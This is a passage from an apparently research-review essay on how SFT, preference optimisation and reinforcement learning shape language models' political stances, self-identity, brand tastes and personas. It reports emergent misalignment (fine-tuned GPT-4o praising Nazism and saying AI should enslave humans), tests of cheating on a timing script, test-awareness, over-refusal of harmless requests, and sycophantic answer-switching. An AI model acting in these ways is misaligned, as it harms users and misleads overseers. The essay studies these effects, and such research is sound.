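Bhatia and colleagues attribute both results to the models that wrote the data. They trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which often declined to give opinions, and Alpaca's support to machine-written instruction data, which tends to be agreeable. If they are right, an SFT dataset passes on the tendencies of the model that wrote it, whatever its prompts are about.

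To test this account, the researchers searched each dataset for examples resembling their 550 questions and had GPT-4o classify those examples by stance. It classified 72.3 per cent of the WildChat examples as neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca examples as supportive.

This is good evidence that the models picked up the stances in their data, but weaker evidence about where those stances came from. WildChat and Alpaca differ in their prompts as well as in the models that wrote their responses. Real users bring political arguments to a chatbot, whereas Alpaca's synthetic prompts mostly set tasks, and the same model might hedge on political arguments but not on tasks. WildChat's responses also came from more than one model, with GPT-3.5 writing them in 76 per cent of the conversations in the full dataset and versions of GPT-4 writing the rest (Feuer and Hegde, 2025, *WILDCHAT-50M*).

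Fine-tuning on Alpaca seems to give models a set of particular views more than a general habit of agreeing. In all four models, it raised support for gender equality and abortion but slightly lowered support for the death penalty. A model that had only learned to approve of things should have become more favourable to the death penalty too. When asked about closing the gates, the Alpaca version of Qwen-3-4B disagreed with the suggestion and praised immigration.

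A better test of the author's influence would keep the prompts fixed and change only the model that answers them. Feuer and Hegde did this for other purposes, having more than 50 open models answer the prompts in WildChat and then fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on one model's responses at a time. The students copied their teachers' formatting closely. In answers to 80 test prompts, Qwen2.5-72B used bold text 741 times and its student 808 times, while Llama-3.3-70B used it 406 times and its student 331 times. The two students shared a base model and training prompts, so the difference between them came from their teachers' responses.

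Skills didn't carry over the same way. Feuer and Hegde compared the two teachers on six benchmarks, and the better teacher had the better student only half the time, no better than chance. They conclude that students readily inherit clarity, comprehensiveness and tone, but inherit knowledge and mathematics only from data chosen for that purpose. Their evidence about tone is less direct than their evidence about formatting, because it comes from a judge model's scores and comments.

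Student models pick up their teacher's grammatical habits as well as its visible formatting. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares students using short sequences of parts of speech that are typical of each teacher, such as an adjective followed by two nouns. In both mathematics and conversation, students reproduced their own teacher's sequences more than those of other teachers.

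These experiments make it plausible that a student also inherits its teacher's readiness to take a side, but they didn't measure stances. Feuer and Hegde have published several models' answers to the WildChat prompts, so researchers could test this fairly cheaply by training one base model separately on each model's answers and asking the resulting students the 550 questions from *Value Drifts*.

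### What was already in the base model

A stance in a fine-tuned model isn't necessarily one that SFT created, because the base model may already have had it. When Bhatia and colleagues asked the base version of Qwen-3-4B about closing the gates to immigrants, it answered that immigration enriches communities and contributes to the economy. The version fine-tuned on Alpaca gave much the same answer, while the version fine-tuned on WildChat replied that it had no opinions and listed arguments on both sides. In this one example, SFT on WildChat seems to have covered up a stance that the base model already had.

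Olmo 3 provides broader evidence for this. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the stances in the training data with those of the model at each stage of the Instruct line. They used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement by varying its wording and the instructions. They scored the model on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The base model leaned in the same direction as the later checkpoints, which differed only in how strongly they leaned.

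The SFT data contained less political content than the pretraining data, but it was more one-sided. Using language models as classifiers, Ceron and colleagues labelled 2.27 per cent of the sampled SFT documents as left-leaning and 0.36 per cent as right-leaning. That is a ratio of about six to one, compared with 1.8 to one in the main pretraining data. Stances on five of the eight issues were also significantly stronger in the SFT data than in the pretraining data. So SFT may have strengthened a lean that came from pretraining.

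The base model's stances correlated with those in its pretraining data at 0.91 to 0.92, and the SFT model's stances correlated with those in its SFT data at 0.96. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that the link between data and model already exists after pretraining. However, each correlation rests on only eight issues. The pretraining datasets they examined, including those of other models, also correlate with one another at an average of 0.96. When every dataset leans the same way, a model's stances will match even those that had no effect on it. The base models' answers were also inconsistent, so the strength of their stances is hard to compare with that of later checkpoints.

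*Value Drifts* and this study are compatible if SFT mostly controls how openly and strongly a model expresses its stances, while pretraining has more influence over their direction. The evidence doesn't establish that division. Liu and colleagues moved one base model almost all the way from one party's answers to the other's, so SFT can also set the direction when the data are one-sided enough. WildChat and Alpaca had no such deliberate slant.

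### Gemini after SFT alone

The models in *Value Drifts* are small and the datasets are old by the standards of commercial systems. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports a related result for much larger models. The company's interpretability team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's own SFT data mixture, without reinforcement learning. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had gone through all of post-training.

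The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- how often the model made the wrong choice in a dilemma about alignment, and how often it showed awareness that it was being tested;
- how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often it complied with harmful ones;
- how often it cheated when asked to speed up an algorithm, with a timing script that it could not edit;
- how often various unwanted behaviours appeared in its responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers.

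The team describes the scores of the SFT-only and production models as "remarkably similar" and says it had expected otherwise. The result helps show which training stage produces these behaviours, because the comparison uses a real developer's data. If later training had been responsible, the SFT-only models should have behaved quite differently.

But the post credits the combination of pretraining and SFT. It doesn't report how the pretrained models score without SFT, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to SFT. One reader asked about those scores. Others asked whether the team had used the same data and settings as the production models, and whether "SFT" included training on the outputs of a model with special instructions. Such outputs can contain deliberately designed behaviour, so the answer affects how to interpret the result.

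The SFT data may also reflect earlier reinforcement learning. The follow-up post *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* discusses filtering "rollouts" out of the SFT data, which implies that a model wrote at least some of the responses. If that model had been through reinforcement learning, SFT would pass on some of what the model had learned there. The SFT-only Gemini would then resemble the production version partly because it had imitated a model trained in a similar way.

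Google DeepMind presents the finding as an informal update and warns that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The tests limit it further because several of the measures come from automatic raters, and the team expects many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts to be false positives. The tests also measure rates of bad behaviour, not preferences between brands, countries or policies. Two models can refuse the same share of requests and still refuse different ones. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety has little effect. In that case, a developer with stronger training at that stage would get a different result.

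### Pipelines in which SFT matters less

Some results from open models agree with the Gemini finding. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measures social stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B with CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. The model scored 0.591 after SFT, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of RLVR, where 0.5 means no preference. Training after SFT evidently changed this bias little, though the bias may have existed before SFT.

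SFT on task-specific data can also change a finished assistant. *Value Drifts* starts from base models, but *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) further trains four models that already follow instructions. SFT caused substantial but uneven changes, with the largest in safety and in how well users can control the model. RLVR improved task performance and preserved more of the earlier behaviour.

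SFT is not the decisive stage in every pipeline. *Value Drifts* found little change from preference optimisation with two standard datasets, but larger changes when the researchers gave the preferred and rejected responses opposite stances. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate at which the model gives in to a user's view more than doubles at DPO without any such intervention and stays high through RLVR, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

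The other counterexample concerns a preference for harmless options over harmful ones, which *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) measures at each training stage of the 32B models. In Olmo 3.1 Instruct, this preference is no stronger after SFT than in the base model, then rises sharply at DPO. In Olmo 3 Think, it stays close to the base model's level at every stage, even though Think also goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR in the same order. Where a preference appears therefore depends on the data at each stage as well as the order of the stages.

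## How training examples change preferences they never mention

WildChat makes models more neutral by giving them examples of neutrality, but the student models in Liu and colleagues' study acquired a teacher's political leanings from data with no explicit opinion questions. This may be because a response gives evidence about its writer as well as its subject. If an answer about houseplants reads like the work of a cautious professional, training on it may make the model more likely to write like one on every subject, including politics.

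### The persona selection model

*The persona selection model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, sets out this idea. It treats a base model as a source of many possible speakers, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and earlier AI systems. The base model's predictions therefore imply a range of possible AI assistants, some helpful and others rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence, adding weight to the personas that would probably have written the response and reducing the weight of the rest. Post-training still leaves a range of personas, so the context of a conversation can bring out different ones.

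This is Bayes' rule. If persona $k$ has probability $P(k)$ before training, then after an example with prompt $x$ and response $y$ its probability is

$$P(k \mid x, y) = \frac{P(k)\,P(y \mid x, k)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P(y \mid x, j)}.$$

Suppose there are only two personas, a careful adviser with a probability of 30 per cent and an opinionated columnist with 70 per cent. The adviser ends 60 per cent of answers with a caveat, and the columnist 20 per cent. Each training example that ends with a caveat therefore triples the odds in favour of the adviser. The odds start at 3 to 7 and reach 81 to 7 after three such examples, which gives the adviser a probability of 92 per cent.

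Suppose the adviser declines to take a side on the death penalty 80 per cent of the time and the columnist 10 per cent. Before training, the model declines in $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 31$ per cent of cases. After training on the three examples, it declines in 74 per cent, even if all three were about houseplants.

How much an example shifts these probabilities also depends on its prompt. If the user had asked for a caveat, the adviser might have supplied one 95 per cent of the time and the columnist 90 per cent. Three such examples would raise the adviser's probability only from 30 to about 34 per cent, because both characters would usually include a caveat when asked. Developers use this effect in inoculation prompting, where they add a request for some unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the behaviour is weaker evidence about the character behind it.

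Real training is slower and differs from Bayes' rule in other ways. The calculation assumes that one persona wrote all the examples. If 40 per cent of the responses in a large dataset ended with a caveat, Bayes' rule would eventually assign nearly all the probability to the adviser, whose habits fit that figure slightly better than the columnist's. An even mixture of the two would fit the figure exactly, so it would give the lowest SFT loss. Marks and colleagues also think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is only an update of this kind, since post-training creates some new internal features.

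The model explains some otherwise odd results. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming that the United States had 38 states. A writer who used those names would probably have lived when there were 38 states, even though the names themselves have nothing to do with the number of states.

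### Students that call themselves Claude

A 2026 experiment tested whether fine-tuning on ordinary answers could change what a model calls itself. The researchers took 1,000 everyday prompts from a public dataset with human-written answers and collected new answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They removed every example that mentioned a model, a company or anything else related to AI identity. They fine-tuned open models with LoRA, each on one set of answers, and used the human answers as a control. They then asked each fine-tuned model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

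Before fine-tuning, the 32B base version of Olmo 3 called itself GPT in 25.6 per cent of its answers. This rose to 45.5 per cent after training on human-written answers and 70.5 per cent after training on GPT-4o's. The model called itself Claude 2.8 per cent of the time after training on the human-written answers, 52.8 per cent after training on Claude Sonnet 4's and 54.0 per cent after training on Claude Sonnet 5's.

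In the control, fine-tuning on human answers raised the GPT figure by 20 points, partly because the fine-tuned model named some AI system more often. So only the remaining 25 points of the increase with GPT-4o's answers are due to those answers in particular. The corresponding effect for Claude Sonnet 4 is 50 points.

The researchers think the models learned the connection between a chatbot's writing style and its name in pretraining. Olmo 3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times, and recent web text includes many chatbot answers, so a base model can learn both how Claude writes and that the writer of such text calls itself Claude. Across nine base models, the effect was stronger in those with more recent training data. Pythia, whose data predate ChatGPT, showed no effect for GPT. Students also tended to name older, more widely discussed models than the one that had taught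 them. For example, a Qwen model trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Not every teacher had this effect. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 made little difference to Olmo 3. The researchers suggest that newer models write less like the chatbots in the pretraining data, which might explain GPT-5.5's small effect. But Claude Sonnet 5 is newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and affected Olmo 3 just as much, so age can't be the whole explanation.

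To separate style from content, the researchers had another model rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in broken "caveman" English and remove the formatting. They tried the rewritten answers on the three finished assistants that had responded most to the originals. The rewriting removed nearly all the effect in two of them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the original 66 points remained, so the content of the answers must also have pointed to Claude.

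This mechanism works only if the student's earlier training data included text about the teacher, but the two needn't share a base model. It therefore differs from the mechanism in the number-sequence experiments in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, where the text has no recognisable style.

The researchers trained each student with only one random seed, so small differences between teachers may be noise. A gap of 50 points is much less likely to be noise, although a second run might give a somewhat different figure. Results also varied widely among ten already post-trained models, and some hardly changed. Developers often train their assistants to give a particular name, which could hide the effect.

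A student that calls itself Claude doesn't necessarily share Claude's views. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's responses, the post-trained Qwen3.5-397B called itself Claude in 40.3 per cent of its answers, compared with 4.0 per cent after training on human responses. The researchers asked this Claude-trained student 20 politically sensitive questions about China, five times each, and it kept Qwen's positions. When asked about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China all five times, while Claude Sonnet 4 hedged all five times.

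This is evidence against a strong version of the persona account, in which a student that recognises its teacher's style takes on the teacher's whole character. But the test is a hard one for that account to pass. Qwen's positions on China may come from direct training, which 1,000 answers on other topics could easily be too few to undo, and the student still didn't call itself Claude in most of its answers. Asking a base model the same questions would be more informative.

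### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known case of narrow training with broad effects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice.

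It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a set of eight such questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In their control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The two insecure-code models started from the same weights and learned the same responses, yet only one became broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as what it writes. The persona account predicts this, for the same reason that a caveat reveals little about its writer if the user requested it.

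The effect doesn't depend on earlier safety training. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also became misaligned, apparently more than the post-trained version. This comparison is unreliable because the fine-tuned base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, where it was hard to tell a malicious answer from another piece of insecure code.

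The strength of the effect also depends on format. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue number sequences while instructed to be evil, then trained another copy on the numbers without the instruction. The data contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained copy gave misaligned answers mostly when a question was structured like the training prompts. Models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in a code format. Format should have mattered less if training had simply made the assistant malicious.

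*Nature* published the study, but its reviewers disagreed about what it showed. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee thought that fine-tuning in effect inferred the motives behind the responses and strengthened them. Another thought the evidence was too weak to show that the models had learned misaligned personas, because only a minority of answers were malicious, and on one set of questions the rate was about 3 per cent or less for every model except GPT-4o. This referee suggested that a request for insecure code might act as a strong harmless context, and that the training might weaken a general tendency to refuse. The second suggestion fits poorly with the finding that models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests.

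### Persona features

Some researchers have looked for personas in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

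The researchers trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, then compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test questions and artificially changed each one, a method called steering. Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on speech by morally dubious characters. Several of the others related to sarcasm.

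Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made 57 per cent of its answers misaligned. Steering the misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment. The feature's activity perfectly separated the models trained on bad data from those trained on good data. It rose even when only 5 per cent of the training data were bad, which was too little to produce any misaligned answers in the tests.

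The misalignment was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code lowered the insecure-code model's misalignment rate from 17.7 to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5 per cent. This would make sense if fine-tuning had mainly strengthened a character the model could already imitate, since a few contrary examples could then weaken it.

But the toxic persona doesn't explain everything the fine-tuned models did. Steering towards it never made GPT-4o give factually incorrect answers in the researchers' tests, whereas the models trained on bad advice did so in 61 to 92 per cent of cases. No single feature reproduced any of these models' full pattern of behaviour. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers written by people instead of by a model had weaker effects, causing broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original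 was already slightly misaligned.

Later work supports the general finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and steering individual features made up to 62 per cent of answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when researchers completely removed a small set of persona directions, the misalignment did not return in a second pass over the data. Softer penalties had failed in earlier studies because training bypassed them.

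*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found the effect more brittle than earlier studies implied. The effect may partly reflect features of the datasets, such as response length. The models' internal representations also moved back and forth during training, whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. This makes it harder to argue that fine-tuning switches a model from one stable persona to another.

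Evidence also suggests that the new persona isn't one consistent character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on six kinds of bad data. They showed each model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled. The table also gives the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

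| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Gave a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports advice, bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

The models trained on legal and security advice were about as harmful as the first group, but always described themselves as aligned. When asked to pick out their own answers, they also tended not to choose the harmful ones they had written. All these models share every stage of training except the last, and a harmfulness test alone would have missed a large difference between them. If a single malicious persona were behind the harmful answers, it should have affected what the models said about themselves as well as what they did.

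### Whether personas share a representation of preference

If a model can take on many personas, each might have its own way of representing what it prefers, or they might all use the same one. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, investigated this by using forced choices to measure the utilities of 6,000 tasks for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts the utility $\hat{\mu}$ of a task from the model's activations $x$:

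$$\hat{\mu} = w^\top x + b.$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space that the researchers call the preference vector. In Gemma, the probe's predictions for tasks left out of its training had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities.

The researchers trained this probe on the default assistant and applied it to six other personas that they created with prompts. One was an evil character whose preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.146. If the probe had learned only the assistant's preferences, its predictions should have correlated about that poorly with the evil character's preferences. Instead, the correlation was +0.243. The probe must therefore detect something that both personas use, although this correlation accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil character's preferences.

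Steering had a much larger effect. The researchers added the preference vector to Gemma's activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it for the other. On average across the six personas, Gemma chose a given task about 5 per cent of the time when steered against it and about 95 per cent when steered towards it. Steering could also make the evil character choose harmless tasks, which suggests that the vector does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

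The evidence is weaker for personas created by training, which matter most for differences between sibling models. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadistic character and found almost no transfer in either direction, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant transferred to fine-tuned characters better than the similarity of their preferences would predict. It's unclear why the results disagree, because the two experiments used different models, characters and training data. Steering also didn't work on Qwen as it had on Gemma.

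A conference abstract for *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas", but the revised version says only that "some preference information transfers". The weaker claim fits the evidence better. It is consistent with fine-tuning changing a model's preferences by changing which options an existing representation marks as good, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning usually works this way.

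### How much the persona account explains

The persona account is best at explaining why context matters. An account based only on the responses would predict that training on insecure code has the same effect whether or not the user asked for it. The persona account also explains why a student's ability to imitate a teacher's identity depends on its pretraining data.

The persona account is much less successful at predicting which traits will appear together. A Qwen model that called itself Claude did not move towards Claude's position on Taiwan, and a model that gave harmful legal advice did not describe itself as harmful, though both would have been reasonable to expect. One can always propose a more complicated persona afterwards, such as a writer with Claude's style and Qwen's politics, but that isn't a prediction. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the assistant is one coherent character,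 which makes their view more plausible but also harder to test.

Some preferences also show up when a model predicts what a user will write. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one that the model tended to prefer and one that was harmful. In one example, the model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time, and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability, so post-training had created the preference. The researchers suggest that the assistant's traits may carry over into other personas, but they accept that other accounts of post-training can also explain the result.

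A simpler explanation for many of these results is that the training data contain a mild form of the trait, which then spreads to other subjects. Insecure code harms a user who wanted working software. A model that learns to harm users in this way might also give them bad advice, without imitating any particular character. This explanation can also account for the control in which users asked for insecure code, since those responses gave them what they wanted. Liu and colleagues' student models could have learned political leanings from small choices of wording and emphasis in answers about other things.

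The spread of traits can't easily explain why a student calls itself Claude, because formatting a list in a particular way isn't a mild form of having that name. The student needs a learned association between the two. The bird-name experiment supports the persona account if the model inferred a nineteenth-century writer, but the model could also have learned to be old-fashioned and applied this everywhere. When a trait is that broad, the two explanations may differ little in practice.

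Researchers could compare the two explanations more directly by measuring what a base model already associates with a teacher's style. They could show the base model several of the teacher's ordinary answers, then record its preferences in forced choices about politics or brands. If the persona account is right, these preferences should help predict what a student learns from fine-tuning on the same answers. If the simpler explanation is right, the student's preferences should follow whatever faint leanings the answers contain, even when the base model associates the style with different views.

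## How preference optimisation and reinforcement learning shift preferences

Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, train a model to write whatever scores better. Even a tiny difference in score, or one that reflects something nobody meant to reward, can turn a near tie between two options into a strong preference.

### From a small reward gap to a large preference

Training with a reward usually has two aims: to earn a high reward and to keep the model close to its starting point. For one prompt, let $p_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of writing response $y$, $p(y)$ the trained model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training tries to maximise

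$$\sum_y p(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

At the best possible $p$, shifting a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing. That requires $r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$ to have the same value for every response. Solving for $p(y)$, and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives

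$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

For a choice between two options the denominators cancel, so the reward gap divided by $\beta$ is simply added to the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \ln\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose a model chooses $A$ 55 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A reward gap of 0.2 in favour of $A$ adds $0.2/\beta = 2$ to the log-odds, so the trained model chooses $A$ 90 per cent of the time. If the same gap favours $B$, the trained model chooses $A$ only 14 per cent of the time, so two models that started with the same mild preference would finish 76 percentage points apart.

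A reward gap of 0.2 is very small. In the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers usually use to fit reward models, it corresponds to judges who prefer $A$ 55 per cent of the time. Judges who are close to indifferent can therefore produce a model with a clear preference.

The formula applies to whole responses, so $A$ also becomes more likely if the responses that choose it are better organised and the judge rewards organisation.

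DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula shows that $\beta \ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$ equals the reward plus a constant, so DPO treats this quantity as the reward and minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the two responses counts. A stance that both of them take gives DPO very little to learn from.

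Real training often stops short of the optimum. In the *Value Drifts* experiments, a smaller $\beta$ made PPO move the model further, as the formula predicts, but made DPO move it less. This may be because $\beta$ also scales the size of DPO's updates, so a run with a small $\beta$ ends further from its optimum. In reinforcement learning with no penalty, which Olmo 3 uses, the model gets the most reward by always choosing the better-rewarded option, however small the gap, so only the length of training limits how far the model moves.

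### Stances that standard preference data hardly moved

*Value Drifts* continued training its SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. It used two popular datasets, UltraFeedback, which is synthetic, and HH-RLHF, which records human judgements. The table shows how training on UltraFeedback changed the shares of supportive and neutral answers from the WildChat version of Llama-3-3B.

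| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: neutral | DPO: support | DPO: neutral | SimPO: support | SimPO: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

The researchers describe this as minimal to no drift, which slightly understates the change. All three methods made the model more likely to take a side on all three topics. SFT on WildChat had raised its neutral share on immigration by 38 points, and SimPO then lowered it by 17. But the changes were mostly smaller than those from SFT, and results with HH-RLHF were similar.

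The researchers propose that a small "value gap" explains this. In these datasets, the preferred and rejected responses often differ in style or tone but take the same stance. To test the explanation, the researchers built 9,453 pairs with a deliberate gap. For each pair, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it, and the researchers labelled either all the supporting responses or all the opposing ones as preferred.

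When supportive responses were preferred, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model part of the way towards opposition, which had a much lower starting share. Preference optimisation can therefore move stances a long way when the preferred and rejected responses disagree, but how far depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

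The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, since it also underlies DPO. PPO also trains on the model's own responses, and a model that SFT has made mostly neutral may produce too few supportive or opposing answers for the reward to have much effect.

### Brands and sauces that moved

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Most of the 102 models say Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but most say Brooks when asked to recommend some brands and then pick one. The most common pick differs from the most commonly named brand in 26 of 42 categories. For example, models most often name Chrome but pick Firefox, and most often name Delta but pick Singapore Airlines.

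To find out where this taste comes from, Parikh followed three open models through their training: Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Parikh gave each checkpoint a list of three brands in two orders, asked "Which one would you pick?" and compared the probabilities of two brands, the panel's usual pick and the one the panel usually names. SFT changed the pick's share by at most 6 points in either direction. DPO raised it by 24 points in Olmo 3 7B, 16 in Olmo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tulu 3.

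The preference data contain almost no examples that could teach this directly. Parikh searched Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs for requests for recommendations in the 26 categories. The preferred response named the panel's pick three times, and the rejected response named it once. However, the association between these brands and good advice existed before DPO. Tulu 3's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10.

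The shift also appeared outside brands. When Olmo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5 per cent in the base model to 27 per cent after SFT and 67 per cent after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72 to 6 per cent over the same stages. Sauce is an extreme case among the 23 everyday categories in this test, and SFT accounted for a good part of pesto's rise. On average, DPO moved the model's log-odds towards the panel's choice by 0.39, which would turn an even split into about 60 to 40.

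The largest brand effect, the one for pesto, is based on Olmo 3 7B's probabilities, and a user might not see such a large change at DPO in the model's written picks. On lists that the model's own SFT version had produced, the probabilities suggested that the share for the panel's pick rose from 37 to 51 per cent at DPO. When the model wrote out its picks from the same lists, the share rose only from 34 to 36 per cent at DPO, then to 42 per cent after reinforcement learning. Written picks moved more at DPO in the other two models, by 11 points in Tulu 3 and 15 in Olmo 3.1 32B, so those two models are better evidence for the general claim.

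### Contrast between answers, or the judge's own taste

The two studies' results differ less in size than their descriptions suggest. One describes changes of up to 27 points as minimal, while the other treats 11 points as a shift in taste. The starting point also matters, because a given reward changes a share most when it is close to 50 per cent, as the brand choices were after SFT. A shift in log-odds that takes a brand from 52 to 76 per cent would take a rarely expressed stance from 5 to only 13 per cent.

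The rest of the difference could come from the contrast between the paired responses. About half of Olmo 3's pairs contrast Qwen3 32B with the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Suppose that a model $C$ writes every preferred response and a model $R$ every rejected one. The reward that best explains the labels is then

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

The formula for the optimum implies that the student becomes more likely to write whatever $C$ writes more often than $R$ does, even if $C$ rarely writes it. A large model may sound more like a well-informed reviewer than a tiny one does, and a student that moves towards that voice could also pick up a reviewer's taste in shoes without seeing any shoe recommendations.

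This can't be the whole explanation, because Tulu 3's picks also moved, and its preference pairs have no built-in gap between a large model and a small one. GPT-4o rated responses from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated response became the preferred one. Parikh therefore tested whether DPO had passed on GPT-4o's own preferences. In categories where GPT-4o and Tulu 3's base model favour different brands, DPO moved Tulu 3 towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 2 to 14. This is modest evidence that it had, and the test used a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data.

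The same test on Olmo 3, with Qwen3 32B's favourite brands in place of the judge's, found no clear effect (−4 and +3 points in the two models). This result counts against simple imitation of the teacher, but not against the contrast account. If Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B favour Brooks equally, the pairs do not push the student towards Brooks. Testing the contrast account would require comparing how strongly each Qwen3 model favours a brand, but the brand study used only the larger one.

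### Sycophancy as a test of the contrast account

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the cost of accuracy, using 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study answers correctly at first. The user then objects in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", and the researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong answer. Olmo 3 7B Instruct switched 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent of the time after DPO.

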